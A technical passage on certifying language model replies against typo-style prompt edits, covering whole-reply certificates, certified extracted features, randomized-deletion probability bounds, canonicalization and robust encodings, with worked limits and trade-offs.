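**The whole reply.** The strictest choice is to require exactly the same text for every misspelled version of the prompt. If the model always picks its highest-scoring token, each step is a classification whose classes are the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose a method can certify the choice at step t for up to r_t edits to the prompt, given the tokens written so far. The entire reply then stays the same for up to

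min(r₁, r₂, …, r_T)

edits, where T is the number of tokens in the reply. The first token is the same for every permitted version of the prompt, so the second step starts from the same partial reply, and so on to the end.

One uncertain step can reduce the whole radius to zero. If the model is almost equally inclined to write "about" and "roughly", a typo may change which word it chooses, although the meaning would be the same. Sampling also adds computation, since a 200-token reply needs a million model runs at 5,000 per vote. Keeping the total chance of a false certificate at 5% limits each step's error rate to 0.025%.

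Certifying one feature of a model's reply, such as the final number in a solution or whether the reply tells a patient to see a doctor, is usually more sensible than certifying the whole reply. Let M be the language model and h a program that extracts this feature. Then h(M(x)) is an ordinary classifier, and random deletion can in principle certify it without any knowledge of how M works. The certificate does not cover the rest of the reply, and if h extracts the feature incorrectly, the certificate applies to the incorrect value.

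Voting over copies with randomly deleted words cannot certify the answers to some maths problems. Suppose a solution depends on a number that appears only once, and the model never finds the right answer without it. If each word is deleted with probability p, the number survives in a share 1 − p of the copies, so the correct answer can win at most that share of the vote. Under the formula from CERT-ED, certifying against one word edit requires a lead of at least 2(1 − p) over the runner-up, which is twice the largest share the correct answer can win, so no deletion rate works.

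The method has to fail here because one edit can change the number and therefore the correct answer. If numbers are exempt from both the attacker's edits and the random deletions, the proof still works, because all the numbers then belong to the part that the original and altered problems share. But words such as "twice" and "each" can be just as essential, and they create the same obstacle.

**The probabilities of different replies.** Many systems choose tokens at random, so even the same prompt can lead to different replies. A certificate can then limit how far the probability of any kind of reply may shift. Consider a system that deletes each word of the prompt with probability p and writes one reply to what remains. By the bound from RS-Del, r word edits can change the probability of any property of the reply by at most

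1 − p^r.

With p = 0.9, one edit changes the probability of harmful advice, or of any other kind of output, by at most 10 percentage points. This limit holds without a vote and without defining the property in advance. However, the model would receive only a tenth of the prompt and would rarely write a useful reply. With p = 0.1, it would receive most of the prompt, but the limit would be 90 points.

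Canonicalization avoids these difficulties because its guarantee for classifiers also holds for replies of any length or, if the model samples, for the probabilities of different replies. But it covers only changes that the canonicalizer undoes, such as extra spaces, not typos in general.

Robust encodings cover more, and checking every possible code works for replies as well as labels. But an encoding that turns "aunt" into "at" usually loses too much information for a text generator, which may need to repeat the original words in its reply, even if a classifier can still find the right label.

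For some requests, such as listing the spelling mistakes in a paragraph, the reply should change with every typo. When the task is to correct misspelled text, however, every misspelled version of a sentence should produce the original sentence, so it makes sense to certify the exact output. Even then, no method can succeed for a string that is a typo of two different sentences, because the correct reply depends on which one the writer meant.
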